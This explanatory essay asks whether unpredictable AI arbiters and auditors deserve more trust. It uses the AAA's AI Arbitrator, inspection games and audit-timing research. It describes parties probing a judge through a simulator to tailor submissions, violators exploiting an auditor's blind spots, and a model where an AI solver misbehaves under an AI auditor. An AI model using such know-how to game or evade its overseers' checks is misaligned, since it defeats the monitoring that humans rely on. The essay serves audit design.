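# Unpredictability as a source of credibility for AI arbiters and auditors

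## What an unpredictable AI judge is and why it might be trusted more

An AI judge is any AI system whose output decides or strongly shapes a verdict. It may be an arbiter, which settles a dispute between parties, or an auditor, which checks one party against a standard such as a safety code or a marking scheme. People with a stake in a verdict have long tried to work out beforehand what will satisfy the judge. Software makes this easier, because a party can often get hold of the same system, or a close imitation, and experiment with it. This raises the question of whether verdicts deserve more trust when nobody can predict the judge or try it out in advance.

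Suppose a contractor believes that a customer owes $18,000 for extra work on a renovation. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, runs a service called the AI Arbitrator, in which an AI system analyses the papers in a case and drafts a decision for a human arbitrator. Before filing, the contractor can test a draft claim in a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI reasoning, according to the law firm Dechert. The simulated decision goes against the contractor because nothing in the draft shows that the customer approved the extra work. The contractor might then find and attach an email in which the customer agreed to it. Or the contractor might add no evidence and rewrite the account of a vague conversation on site until the simulated decision changes. Only the email gives an arbitrator a better reason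 to find for the contractor.

The rewriting is gaming, which means changing a submission or one's conduct to win a better verdict without improving what the verdict ought to measure. Gaming is sometimes hard to tell from honest improvement. A clear chronology, for instance, helps a truthful claimant and helps the judge avoid mistakes. A workable test is whether a party who deserved to lose could have made the same change just as easily. A contractor can rewrite a paragraph whether or not the customer approved the work, but can produce the approval email only if the customer did, forgery aside.

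Gaming matters because it damages credibility, which is how good a verdict is as evidence about the merits, given that the party judged wanted to influence it. Suppose half of all claims deserve to win, and a judge upholds 80% of the deserving claims and 20% of the undeserving ones. An outsider who hears only that a claim succeeded should be 80% confident that it deserved to. Now suppose half of the undeserving claimants learn to write claims that the judge upholds 80% of the time. The judge then upholds 50% of undeserving claims overall, and the outsider's confidence should drop to about 62%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

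### The argument in three premises

The case for unpredictability rests on three premises:

1. Parties shape their submissions to the verdict they foresee.
2. Shaping a submission is often cheaper than improving what it describes.
3. What parties cannot foresee, they cannot shape to.

If all three hold, parties facing a judge they cannot predict lose the easy way to get a good verdict. Only improving their merit is then worth the effort, so a favourable verdict is better evidence of merit.

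The first premise is easy to support. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a set of slides by the AAA's chief technology and innovation officer, lists among the emerging questions that parties already use AI to simulate outcomes. A party may do this only to decide whether to settle, which harms nobody, but it could also use the same forecast to redraft.

How far the second premise holds depends on what is being judged. By the time a dispute reaches an arbiter, the events are over, and a contractor who never obtained written approval cannot go back and get it. Unless the parties find overlooked evidence, they can change only how they present their case, which takes an afternoon. An auditor, however, often judges conduct that is still going on. A restaurant that expects an inspector to measure the temperature of its refrigerators can turn the thermostat down, which makes the food safer.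 When complying is easier than appearing to comply, a predictable judge improves conduct, and unpredictability would lose some of that benefit.

The third premise is too strong as it stands, since parties are seldom wholly in the dark. It does better as a statement about costs and gains. A party will make a change to its submission when

Δp × V > c,

where Δp is the rise in the chance of winning that the party expects from the change, V is the sum at stake and c is the cost of making the change. Unpredictability works on Δp. If the contractor knows that one particular edit adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning $18,000, that edit is worth $1,800. If the contractor knows only that one edit out of ten has this effect and that the other nine do nothing, each is worth $180 in expectation, and securing the gain means paying for all ten. Should some of the ten do harm, the whole exercise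 may stop being worthwhile.

By the same arithmetic, an edit that works on nearly every judge keeps its full value even when the party doesn't know which judge will rule. If a confident tone sways all the candidate models, choosing one at random does nothing to discourage that tone. Unpredictability protects a verdict against edits tailored to the quirks of one judge or one set of criteria, but not against edits that exploit weaknesses they all share.

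### Where the uncertainty sits and where it comes from

People call quite different arrangements unpredictable. A party may not know whether anyone will check its case, as when a tax office examines one return in twenty. It may know that a check is coming but not which criteria the checker will apply, like a student who has the syllabus but not the exam questions. It may know the criteria but not which judge will apply them. Or it may know all of this and still be unable to predict the verdict.

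Different kinds of unpredictability harm different people. A firm that does not know whether it will be audited can still know exactly what the rules require, and if it obeys them, the uncertainty does it almost no harm. Uncertainty about the criteria does more harm to honest parties, who may prepare for the wrong thing. When the verdict is uncertain, a party with a good case can lose through no fault of its own. An arbiter cannot choose which cases to examine at random, the option that harms innocent parties least, because it must decide every claim that comes to a decision.

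Any of these uncertainties can come from a random draw, from secrecy, or from a judge whose reasoning is too complex to anticipate, but some are harder for a determined party to overcome. A properly run draw stays unpredictable even when everyone knows the procedure and the odds, as long as nobody can see or influence the result early. Secrecy lasts until somebody leaks the criteria or infers them from enough past verdicts. Until then, insiders can predict verdicts that outsiders cannot, and outsiders cannot tell a hidden standard from favouritism. Complexity requires neither randomness nor secrecy, but a party can defeat it by testing the judge. A contractor with a simulator can submit a draft and read the result without understanding how the model works.

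An AI judge's verdict can be unpredictable to the parties while they write their submissions and still be reproducible by a reviewer who later has the full record. Computers generate their random choices from a number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can repeat those choices. An arbitral body could draw the seed after both sides have filed, so that neither can tailor its submission to it, and then store the seed with the model, the instructions and the submissions. A reviewer who reruns the judgment from this record on the same software should get the same verdict. Exam boards similarly keep a paper secret until the exam and publish it afterwards.

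Unpredictability doesn't make a judge accurate either. A coin flip is impossible to game, but it carries no information about the merits, so the outsider in the earlier example would stay at 50% whatever the result. A model that reacts to the order of the exhibits may be just as hard to predict, and it is wrong when the order decides the case. Unpredictability can remove one reason for discounting a verdict, the suspicion that the winner tailored its case to what the judge was known to reward. But the judge still needs a separate ability to tell strong cases from weak ones.

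### How an LLM judge turns text into a verdict

Most of the AI judges discussed here are LLM judges, which are built on large language models. An operator puts the instructions, the criteria and the submission into one text, and the model continues it one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where the temperature T is a setting that the operator usually controls. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step engineers call sampling, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the continuation contains a score or a finding, usually after some written analysis. If "allowed" scores one point higher than "denied" and these are the only two candidates, the judge writes "allowed" 73%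 of the time at T = 1, 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and practically always as T approaches zero. Because each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, an early pick in the analysis can change the finding at the end.

Verdicts also depend on wording and model version, even with sampling switched off. Rephrasing an instruction or a claim shifts the raw scores, sometimes enough to reverse the result. When the operator replaces the model with a newer version, the scores shift in every case at once, so a draft that succeeded in a trial run in May may fail in June. To a party this looks like luck, although no random draw was involved.

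Verdict noise is a narrower concept, the variation in a judge's verdict when it judges the same submission again under the same instructions. Researchers have measured it in LLM judges. Under the formula above, it should be largest in close cases, where two findings are almost equally probable. A small change of wording also has the most effect in these cases, so noise and the temptation to game the judge tend to occur together.

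### A working example: the AAA's AI Arbitrator

The AAA and its international division opened the AI Arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025 (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool that a major arbitral institution uses to generate awards, which are arbitrators' decisions. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. Law360 (2025) put the number at about 1,400. According to Didia, the AAA evaluated the system against completed cases before launch, using parity with human arbitrators as the benchmark.

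Both parties must opt in; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) gives the fullest account of the process, which has no hearing. The claimant uploads exhibits and legal authority, and the system writes descriptions of them that the claimant can edit. The respondent files an answer, and further replies may follow. The system compiles a checklist for conflicts of interest, the AAA assigns a human arbitrator, and the parties may consent or object to the appointment. The system then summarizes the whole case, and both sides check and comment on the summary. The arbitrator reads the summary and comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. The system then carries out the analysis and drafts a proposed award.

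The human arbitrator makes the final decision. The arbitrator can edit the system's analysis of the key issues and have the system regenerate it, according to AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026, and can also revise the draft award before issuing it. AAA says in its answers to common questions that the arbitrator is responsible for detecting and correcting the system's errors. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that it is questionable whether an award that no human had signed off on would be enforceable under US federal arbitration law. National Law Review reported that, as of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether an award from an AI-assisted process is enforceable.

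The service's scope has grown since the launch. In mid-July 2026, AAA's *AI Arbitration Explained* still described a service for construction cases only, and ruled out disputes that are complex, involve several parties or large sums, or need witnesses. The product page, AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, now also offers it for two-party, documents-only commercial disputes. The July AAA notes restrict the platform to monetary claims, exclude binding arbitration in California, and have users choose between a binding and a non-binding award. In May the limit was $25,000 per claim. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA's advertised savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time therefore began as test results, although the product page now presents similar figures as early results.

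The AAA did not design its system to be unpredictable. Didia's slides give "predictability and auditability" as the reason for its narrow initial scope, and Quinn Emanuel says the system makes outcomes more predictable and consistent by applying reasoning from past awards. The firm then asks whether predictability is worth the trade-off, citing witness credibility and justice in the particular case. The three premises give a separate reason to doubt that it is, because a contractor who can foresee the draft award can tailor its submissions accordingly.

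Some uncertainty remains. According to the AAA, the parties see the summaries but not the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so neither side can adjust its arguments to the draft in the live case. This uncertainty comes from secrecy, which a simulator running on the same reasoning weakens. A forecast made from one party's papers also lacks the opponent's reply, which may change the result. And when drafting the claim, the contractor does not know which arbitrator the AAA will assign or what that person will change.

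How much protection the arbitrator adds depends on how often arbitrators depart from the draft. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, reviewers' tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it contains errors, and fears that arbitrators could become reviewers of the system's output. Gorer is concerned about the independence of the decision, but the point applies equally to gaming. If arbitrators sign nearly every draft unchanged, a party that can predict the model can predict the award.

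## Random checks and the inspection game

When an auditor checks only some cases, a party cannot tell whether its own will be checked. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the study of this arrangement to the cold war, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms control agreements. The basic tool is the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and an inspected party decides whether to violate a rule, each without first seeing the other's choice.

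### Deriving the equilibrium

Suppose a supplier must test every batch of goods before shipping it. Skipping the test saves the supplier g. If the inspector checks an untested batch, the supplier has to run the test, so it loses the saving and also pays a fine f. A check costs the inspector c. An untested batch does damage d unless a check catches it, and the inspector counts that damage as its own loss. Take g = 20, f = 80, c = 1 and d = 10. The two sides' figures can be in different units, because the derivation never compares one side's payoffs with the other's.

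| | Supplier complies | Supplier violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | supplier 0, inspector −1 | supplier −80, inspector −1 |
| Inspector does not check | supplier 0, inspector 0 | supplier +20, inspector −10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the inspector always checks, the supplier complies, and the inspector is paying for checks that find nothing. If the inspector then stops checking, the supplier starts to violate, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a pair of mixed strategies, in which each side chooses between its actions with set probabilities. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its actions, because a side that strictly preferred one action would always take it and restart the cycle.

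Let p be the probability of a check. A supplier who violates expects (1 − p)g − pf, and one who complies gets 0. The two are equal when p = g/(g + f), which is 20/100, or 20%. Now let q be the probability of a violation. The inspector loses c by checking and expects to lose qd by not checking. The two losses are equal when q = c/d, or 10%. One can also read q as the share of suppliers who skip the test, which is one in ten.

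In this equilibrium the inspector loses 1 per case on average, whether it checks (a loss of 1) or doesn't (a 10% chance of losing 10), so it would lose just as much by checking every batch. An outsider also shouldn't fully trust a supplier with a clean record. Out of 100 suppliers, 90 comply, and the inspector catches two violators and misses eight. A supplier that hasn't been caught therefore has a 90/98 chance of being honest, or about 92%.

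### Why a higher fine may leave violations unchanged

The fine appears in the formula for the check rate but not in the formula for the violation rate. If the legislature raises the fine from 80 to 180, the inspector's check rate falls from 20% to 10%, and suppliers still violate 10% of the time. If the higher fine cut violations to 5%, a check would cost 1 and prevent an expected loss of only 0.5, so the inspector would stop checking and suppliers would go back to violating. The inspector has no reason to change course only when the violation rate is 10%. A clean record also becomes slightly weaker evidence of compliance, since 9 in every 100 suppliers now violate without being caught, up from 8.

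The political scientist George Tsebelis brought this argument into the study of crime, where it contradicted the usual view that harsher penalties deter. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) got the same result from two richer models, one in which both sides lack information about each other and one in which they have more than two options. *Does Punishment Matter?*, however, rebuilt the payoffs using mainly British research on offending and concluded that severity may affect offending.

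The derivation above assumes that the inspector adjusts its checks to the violations it expects and gains nothing from the fine itself. If a law or a budget instead fixes the check rate at 20%, a fine of 180 makes a violation worth −20 on average, and suppliers stop violating. In the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector collects the fine, so catching a violator is worth d + f and the violation rate becomes c/(d + f). With the numbers used here, that rate is about 1.1% at a fine of 80 and 0.5% at a fine of 180. However, an auditor funded by fines has a reason to report violations that did not happen.

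Laboratory evidence supports about half of the prediction. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game in which participants could steal from one another and each potential thief had an inspector. A theft earned 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. In theory, inspectors should have checked 83% of the time under the low punishment and 20% under the high one, while thefts stayed at 50% throughout. Instead, the higher punishment reduced both inspections and thefts. Inspectors checked less than predicted when punishment was low and more than predicted when it was high, and thefts fell as a result. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people do not strategize as perfectly as the model assumes.

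In a more recent experiment, inspectors moved the opposite way. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three, in which one member could take money meant for the German Red Cross. When a participant had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers paid for a higher chance of detection at higher sanctions. This is not a direct test of the inspection game, because theft threatened a donation rather than the enforcer's own money. Potential takers saw the sanction but not the detection probability, and on average they expected the same chance of detection whatever the sanction. If people do not infer the check rate from the sanction, an inspector who wants the check rate to deter them has to announce it.

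### Announcing a check rate and keeping to it

Suppose the inspector publicly commits to checking 21% of batches, chosen at random. A supplier that skips the test now expects a payoff of 0.79 × 20 − 0.21 × 80 = −1, so it complies and gains nothing from knowing the rate. The inspector loses 0.21 per case to checks and nothing to damage, compared with a loss of 1 in the equilibrium without an announcement. Any rate above 20% deters skipping, so the inspector can bring its loss as close to 0.2 as it likes.

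The fine also becomes useful if the inspector can commit, that is, bind itself in advance to a rule it might later prefer to break. With a fine of 180, the inspector needs to check only a little over 10% of batches for suppliers to comply. Taken to the limit, this suggests enormous fines and hardly any checks. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) avoids that conclusion by assuming that punishment also harms the auditor. In its example, a hospital audits its employees' access to patient records, and the threat of severe punishment creates a fearful workplace and lowers productivity.

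The inspector will find it difficult to follow through on the announcement, because once every supplier complies, each check costs 1 and prevents nothing. On any given day, the inspector does better by skipping it. Suppliers who foresee this have no reason to believe the announcement, and both sides return to the equilibrium where the inspector loses 1. The inspector needs something that makes skipping difficult, such as an outside body that draws the cases or a duty to publish how many checks it has carried out.

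Delegation can make the problem harder. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that hires an agent to monitor and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. A low count may mean that heavy monitoring has deterred nearly everyone, or that the agent has hardly looked. When several levels of monitoring would produce the same count, the authority can get only the lowest level from an agent motivated by money. Software that draws 21% of cases and runs the checks automatically removes the daily temptation to skip checks, but its operator can still lower the rate.

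Announcing an inspection rate can benefit the inspector without improving compliance. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model audits of whether an AI company has removed the influence of deleted personal data from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete, not just whether to comply. The auditor values both compliance and net revenue, which is fines minus the cost of inspecting. They prove that the auditor always does better by announcing the intensity of its inspections first. But if it puts enough weight on net revenue, it announces a lower intensity than it would have chosen without announcing first, and the company deletes less thoroughly. So anyone judging an announced audit regime needs to know what the auditor is trying to maximize.

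### A limited number of inspections over many periods

Most inspectors deal with the same party repeatedly and have a limited budget. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed a game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other party can count the visits and plans to violate once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) covers Dresher's results and extends them to several violations.

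The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The party gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector visits in the first period, the party can violate safely in the second. If the inspector waits, a visit in the second period is certain, and a party that has not yet violated will comply. Let p be the probability that the inspector visits in the first period. Violating at once gives the party an expected payoff of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Waiting gives it 1 if the visit has already happened and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is p. The two payoffs are equal at p = 1/3. By a similar calculation, the party violates in the first period with a probability of 1/3.

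With one inspection and n periods, the inspector should choose each period except the last with probability 1/(n + 1), and the last with probability 2/(n + 1). An auditor with one visit to make in a year of monthly reports would choose each month from January to November with probability 1/13, and December with probability 2/13. A party that waits until December takes no risk, because by then it knows whether the visit has happened and violates only if it has. Doubling December's probability makes waiting less attractive, because the visit is more likely to be still to come.

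An auditor can follow such a plan without knowing what happened in the periods it skipped. Von Stengel proves that the best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations have succeeded, as long as the penalty stays in proportion to the gain from the violation.

Michael Maschler, another game theorist, let the inspector commit to using what he called a roulette wheel to decide in each period whether to inspect. He also assumed that a caught violation is bad for the inspector, because deterrence has failed. Suppose there are two periods and one visit, and a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an uncaught one, which counts as a loss of 1. Without commitment, the party violates in the first period with a probability of 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is also 2/3. If the inspector commits to a one-in-three chance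 of a first-period visit, the party complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the visit has been used, so the expected loss falls to 1/3.

Commitment therefore works only while inspections remain. A party that can count the inspections knows it is safe after the last one, even if the inspector drew the dates fairly. As a possible extension of the model, von Stengel suggests fixing the overall frequency of inspections, rather than their number, and using a public random device. If each period has an independent draw at the same rate, the party can't use past inspections to predict future ones.

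The audited party must also know the odds of a check without knowing which rounds have been drawn. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a compliance figure in each of twelve rounds, four of which the auditor examines. When the firm knew which rounds had been drawn, it overstated its figure by five percentage points in the other eight and was never caught. When the auditor published only the odds, a firm that overstated in every round lasted 1.3 rounds on average before being caught. The simulated firms follow fixed scripts and have no payoffs, so the results concern detection and do not show whether a real firm would have stopped cheating.

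### Several targets, and checks that depend on the report

When some violations are more tempting than others, checking for all of them equally often wastes checks. Suppose a hospital can audit one of three patient files each day. An employee would gain 80 by looking at a celebrity's file without authorization and 20 by looking at either of two ordinary ones, and the fine is 80. By the formula g/(g + f), the hospital must check the celebrity's file just over 50% of the time and each ordinary file just over 20%. These rates add up to about 90%, so one audit a day can deter every violation. If the hospital checked each file a third of the time, an employee would still expect to gain by looking at the celebrity's file.

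Once the required rates add up to more than the auditor can deliver, it must leave some target under-protected or punish more severely. In the model by Blocki and colleagues, the auditor chooses the audit probabilities and the punishment together, and the other side is assumed to know the strategy and respond as well as it can. They justify this assumption with the computer security principle that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), allows for several auditors who can each examine only certain targets, as when managers review only their own staff. If only one auditor can check a particular pair of files, the check rates for those two files cannot add up to more than 100%, however many other auditors the organization employs.

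An auditor can also let the odds of a check depend on what a party reports. In Robert Townsend's 1979 economic model of costly verification, an investor must pay to find out how well a borrower's project has done. The best contract with non-random checks resembles ordinary debt. The investor always checks borrowers who say the project earned too little to pay the agreed amount, and never checks those who pay it. Nobody gains by falsely claiming to be able to pay, so the investor need not verify that claim.

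Kim Border and Joel Sobel in 1987, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in 1989, studied audits that can be random. Checking every suspicious report usually deters more than necessary, and a lower probability of checking deters enough for less money. In Border and Sobel's model, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, because a rich person would be tempted to report low wealth. In both papers, rewarding people whom an audit shows to have been truthful can also help, because it increases the advantage of honesty over lying without a larger fine.

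Suppose 70% of firms have had safety incidents and 30% have not, and hiding the incidents is worth 20 to a firm against a fine of 80. An auditor that accepts every admission and checks just over 20% of the firms reporting no incidents makes about six checks per hundred firms, while a uniform rate would require twenty. A firm's chance of being checked depends on what it reports, but an honest firm can still work out its own chance. The auditor must again commit to making the checks, because they find nothing once all the firms reporting no incidents are telling the truth.

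### When an AI check costs almost nothing

All these schemes assume that checks are expensive. Suppose an AI auditor can read a supplier's test records for 0.01 instead of 1. In the equilibrium without commitment, the violation rate c/d falls from 10% to 0.1%. The check rate stays at 20%, because it depends only on the supplier's gain and fine. But an inspector who can commit has little reason to stop at 20%. Checking everything costs 0.01 per case, compared with 0.002 for checking one case in five, and it catches violators who misjudge the odds or do not care about them. The inspector also no longer has to estimate the supplier's gain. Random selection serves no purpose if checks cost almost nothing and are always accurate.

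An auditor's mistakes raise the check rate needed to deter violations. Suppose the AI auditor catches 90% of violations in the batches it checks but also wrongly accuses 10% of the honest parties it checks, who then pay the fine. False accusations hurt honest suppliers and weaken deterrence, because suppliers can be fined even if they comply. If λ is the chance that a check catches a violation and α the chance that it accuses an honest party, the inspector needs a check rate above g/(λ(g + f) − αf). With g = 20 and f = 80, this rate is about 24%, and an honest supplier expects to lose about 2 per batch to wrongful fines. Checking every batch would raise that loss to 8. Random selection is therefore still useful, because it limits how often honest suppliers risk a wrongful fine.

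Similar conditions appear when both sides are AI systems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to send them for closer review. Constant auditing of a well-behaved solver is stable only if the auditor loses nothing from audits and false alarms combined. Otherwise the model has the mixed equilibrium described above, and a stronger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate without changing how often the solver behaves well. The two systems do not settle at this equilibrium by themselves as they learn, so the researchers had a third program adjust both sides' rewards during training. With a small language model writing and checking code, this cut confidently wrong answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried.

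AI checks can also require human checks, which take much more time. If software flags suspicious cases and a person must confirm each flag, the person's time is the main constraint. An AI auditor can easily read every restaurant's temperature log, but somebody still has to visit the kitchen to find out whether the log is accurate. Random selection still serves its usual purpose in deciding which kitchens to visit.

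The same reasoning applies to the human arbitrator who reviews an AI system's draft award. If the drafts are usually sound, a careful reading takes time and rarely finds an error, so the arbitrator is like an inspector facing compliant suppliers. The automation bias that Gorer fears would then be a sensible response to incentives as well as a lapse of attention. An institution could give the arbitrator more reason to read closely by occasionally including drafts with known errors, provided it withdrew them before any party received an award.

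### Violations that the auditor cannot see

Checking more often helps only if a check has some chance of finding the violation. For imperfect detection, Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the required check rate as g/(λ(g + f)), where λ is the probability that a check catches a violation. In the supplier's case, the rate is 40% when a check catches half of all violations and 100% when it catches a fifth. Below a fifth, even checking every batch does not deter violations. A larger fine can make up for weak detection, but if λ is zero, a violator still gains however large the fine, even if the auditor checks everything.

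An average detection rate can hide a gap that violators can exploit. If an AI auditor catches 95% of the violations in a test set but misses one kind completely, a party that knows this will choose that kind and face a detection rate of zero. Kolokoltsov and colleagues review a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the violator also picks the method of violation. The inspector in that model chooses the test with the best worst-case performance, which is a better standard for an AI auditor than average accuracy.

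Running the same auditor again does not solve this problem either. If a check catches a violation one time in five, three checks catch it 49% of the time when their misses are independent, but do no better than one check when the auditor misses it for the same reason each time. Lin and colleagues' model assumes independent tests, but they warn that errors may be correlated across tests of the same AI model, which would make additional inspections less valuable.

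Burnat and Davidson give an example in which auditing every round still fails. Their auditor allows for sampling error, so it tolerates a larger discrepancy when a report rests on fewer cases. If the true figure is near 50%, it flags discrepancies of more than about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases, but only those of more than about 10 points with 100 cases. A firm that overstates its figure by 5 points can therefore escape by basing its report on 100 cases. In the simulation, a different test caught the firm at the first audit by flagging any report based on fewer than 500 cases. That test would also flag an honest firm that had only 100 cases to report. Keeping firms uncertain about the criteria might also work, if at least some of the possible criteria would expose the violation.

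## Surprise or schedule: when inspections should be predictable

An auditor who has settled how often to inspect must still decide whether to publish the dates. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) shows that a published schedule is sometimes the cheaper way to keep people working, even though it lets them prepare.

### Why the best timing depends on the job

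In their model, an agent either works or shirks at every moment, and a principal, such as an investor or a regulator, cannot see which. The project ends publicly with either a breakthrough, which arrives at rate G only while the agent works, or a breakdown, which arrives at rate B only while the agent shirks. An inspection costs the principal 1 and, in the simplest version, reveals whether the agent has ever shirked. An agent who fails an inspection loses the job. The principal commits in advance to a rule for timing the inspections and wants the cheapest rule that makes constant work worthwhile for the agent.

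The cheapest rule depends on which ending the agent's work affects more. It is to inspect at equal intervals if G is larger than B, and to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, if B is larger.

Suppose an investor pays a researcher a fixed monthly salary until the project ends. Outside events cancel the project at a rate of 0.1 a month, and if the researcher works, breakthroughs end it at a further 0.1 a month. With no other discounting of the future, a researcher who shirks expects ten months' pay, and one who works expects only five. To make working worthwhile, inspections must cut a shirker's expected pay to five months. A review every 6.9 months is enough, because a shirker has a 50% chance of reaching the first review, and one who reaches it loses all later pay. Random inspections at a rate of 0.1 a month, or one every ten months on average, have the same effect.

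The schedule costs less even though its inspections are closer together. A researcher who works has only a 25% chance of still being on the project after 6.9 months, so most honest projects end before the investor pays for any inspection. On average, the investor pays for 0.33 inspections per project, compared with 0.5 under random timing. A late inspection is good value here because a shirker is twice as likely as a worker to still be on the project when it happens.

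For a guard at a nuclear plant, by contrast, random inspections cost less than scheduled ones. Suppose the guard's job ends for outside reasons at a rate of 0.1 a month, and shirking causes breakdowns, which also end the job, at a further 0.1 a month. Working is worth 1 a month to the guard and shirking 4, so without inspections the guard expects a total of 10 from working and 20 from shirking. Random inspections at a rate of 0.2 a month are just enough to make working worthwhile, and the plant pays for an average of two during a diligent guard's time in the job. Scheduled inspections would have to come every 3.5 months, and the plant would pay for an average of 2.4. A late inspection deters little shirking for its cost, because a shirking guard has probably already caused a breakdown and left.

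### Punishment as a gamble over dates

Ball and Knoepfle explain the difference by the agent's attitude to risk in the timing of punishment. An inspection threatens shirkers only if they still have a job to lose when the inspector arrives. Suppose the plant plans a single inspection and can either toss a coin to choose between month 1 and month 7 or fix the date at about 3.6 months. If the guard is diligent, either plan has a 70% chance of leading to an inspection, so they cost the same. But the coin toss is the bigger threat, because a shirking guard would still be there to be caught 53% of the time, compared with 49% under the fixed date.

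A fixed date deters the researcher more. If the investor tosses the same coin, a shirking researcher is still there for the inspection 70% of the time, compared with 73% for a fixed date that costs the investor the same. A researcher who shirks expects the project to last and so takes a distant punishment seriously, but a guard who shirks expects the job to end soon and worries mostly about the next few weeks, so the chance of a very early inspection is a strong deterrent.

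A constant rate of inspection leaves no period when the guard knows that nobody is coming. If the plant instead spread the possible dates as widely as it could, as the argument so far suggests, a guard who got through month 1 would know that nobody was coming until month 7. A constant rate is the only rule that leaves the guard, at every moment, exactly indifferent between continuing to work and shirking until the next visit. If shirking has no effect on how long the project lasts, random and scheduled inspections cost the same.

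Most real inspections can miss things. In the fuller version of the model, shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, and a second inspection soon after the first will probably find nothing new. The best plan for guard-like work then begins with a period without inspections. When that period ends, there is some chance of an immediate inspection, and after that the inspection rate is constant. If shirking leaves evidence slowly enough, a fixed schedule is best even for guard-like work.

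The model changes again when shirking leaves evidence at rate δ and working removes it at rate ρ. When ρ + G is at least δ + B, random inspections at a constant rate are best, even for many jobs that aim at breakthroughs. Ball and Knoepfle compare this case to cramming for an exam. A student who knows the exam date and can catch up in the last week has no reason to study earlier.

Scheduled inspections can work better than surprise ones when the agent can admit to having fallen out of compliance. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study this case in *Relational enforcement* and find that the principal achieves the most compliance by inspecting on a schedule and suspending inspections while the agent reports a problem.

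### Inspections that also have to inform

The investor and the plant's owner use inspections only as a threat, but a regulator that publishes ratings also wants to know the result. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality switches at random between high and low, with effort making high quality more likely. Customers pay according to the quality they expect and learn the true quality only when the regulator inspects.

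The firm keeps making an effort as long as the next inspection is always soon enough for today's effort to show. Let W be the wait until that inspection, r the firm's discount rate and s the speed at which quality changes. The expected value of e^(−(r + s)W) must then stay at or above a threshold that rises with the cost of effort. If r + s is 1 a year and the threshold is 0.5, scheduled inspections must come at least every 8.3 months, but random ones only once a year on average. Random inspections can be less frequent because a constant rate keeps the firm's incentive just strong enough at all times. Under a schedule, the incentive is weakest right after an inspection, so a gap short enough to sustain effort then makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle.

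However, a random draw can send the inspector back to a firm that passed last week, where there is little to learn. When the regulator needs both effort and information, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy gives each firm a "holiday" from inspections after each one. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and moves the others to a list from which it draws at random, regardless of how long each has been waiting. If the regulator doesn't value information for its own sake, there is no holiday. If firms need little encouragement, perhaps because they care about quality anyway, the policy tends towards a fixed schedule.

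They use the same reasoning to explain why teachers set both surprise quizzes and scheduled exams. Quizzes suit material that students could cram overnight without learning much. Exams suit material that takes sustained study, where the result also helps students decide what to do next.

### Unannounced but predictable: US nursing homes

An unannounced inspection can still be easy to anticipate. US nursing homes must receive an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (2026) that 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. For the first 35 weeks after an inspection, a home could be fairly sure its next routine inspection was not due.

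To see how homes used this knowledge, the researchers built an index of effort from daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and data on care, such as the use of antipsychotic drugs. Effort stayed above its usual level for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check on corrections. It then fell and stayed low until it rose again as the next inspection approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation was associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

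Gandhi and colleagues found that survival predicted from patients' condition before admission stayed flat throughout the cycle, which suggests that a change in the mix of patients did not produce this pattern. Homes also increased their effort sooner in states with shorter gaps between inspections, as one would expect if they were responding to the risk of a visit.

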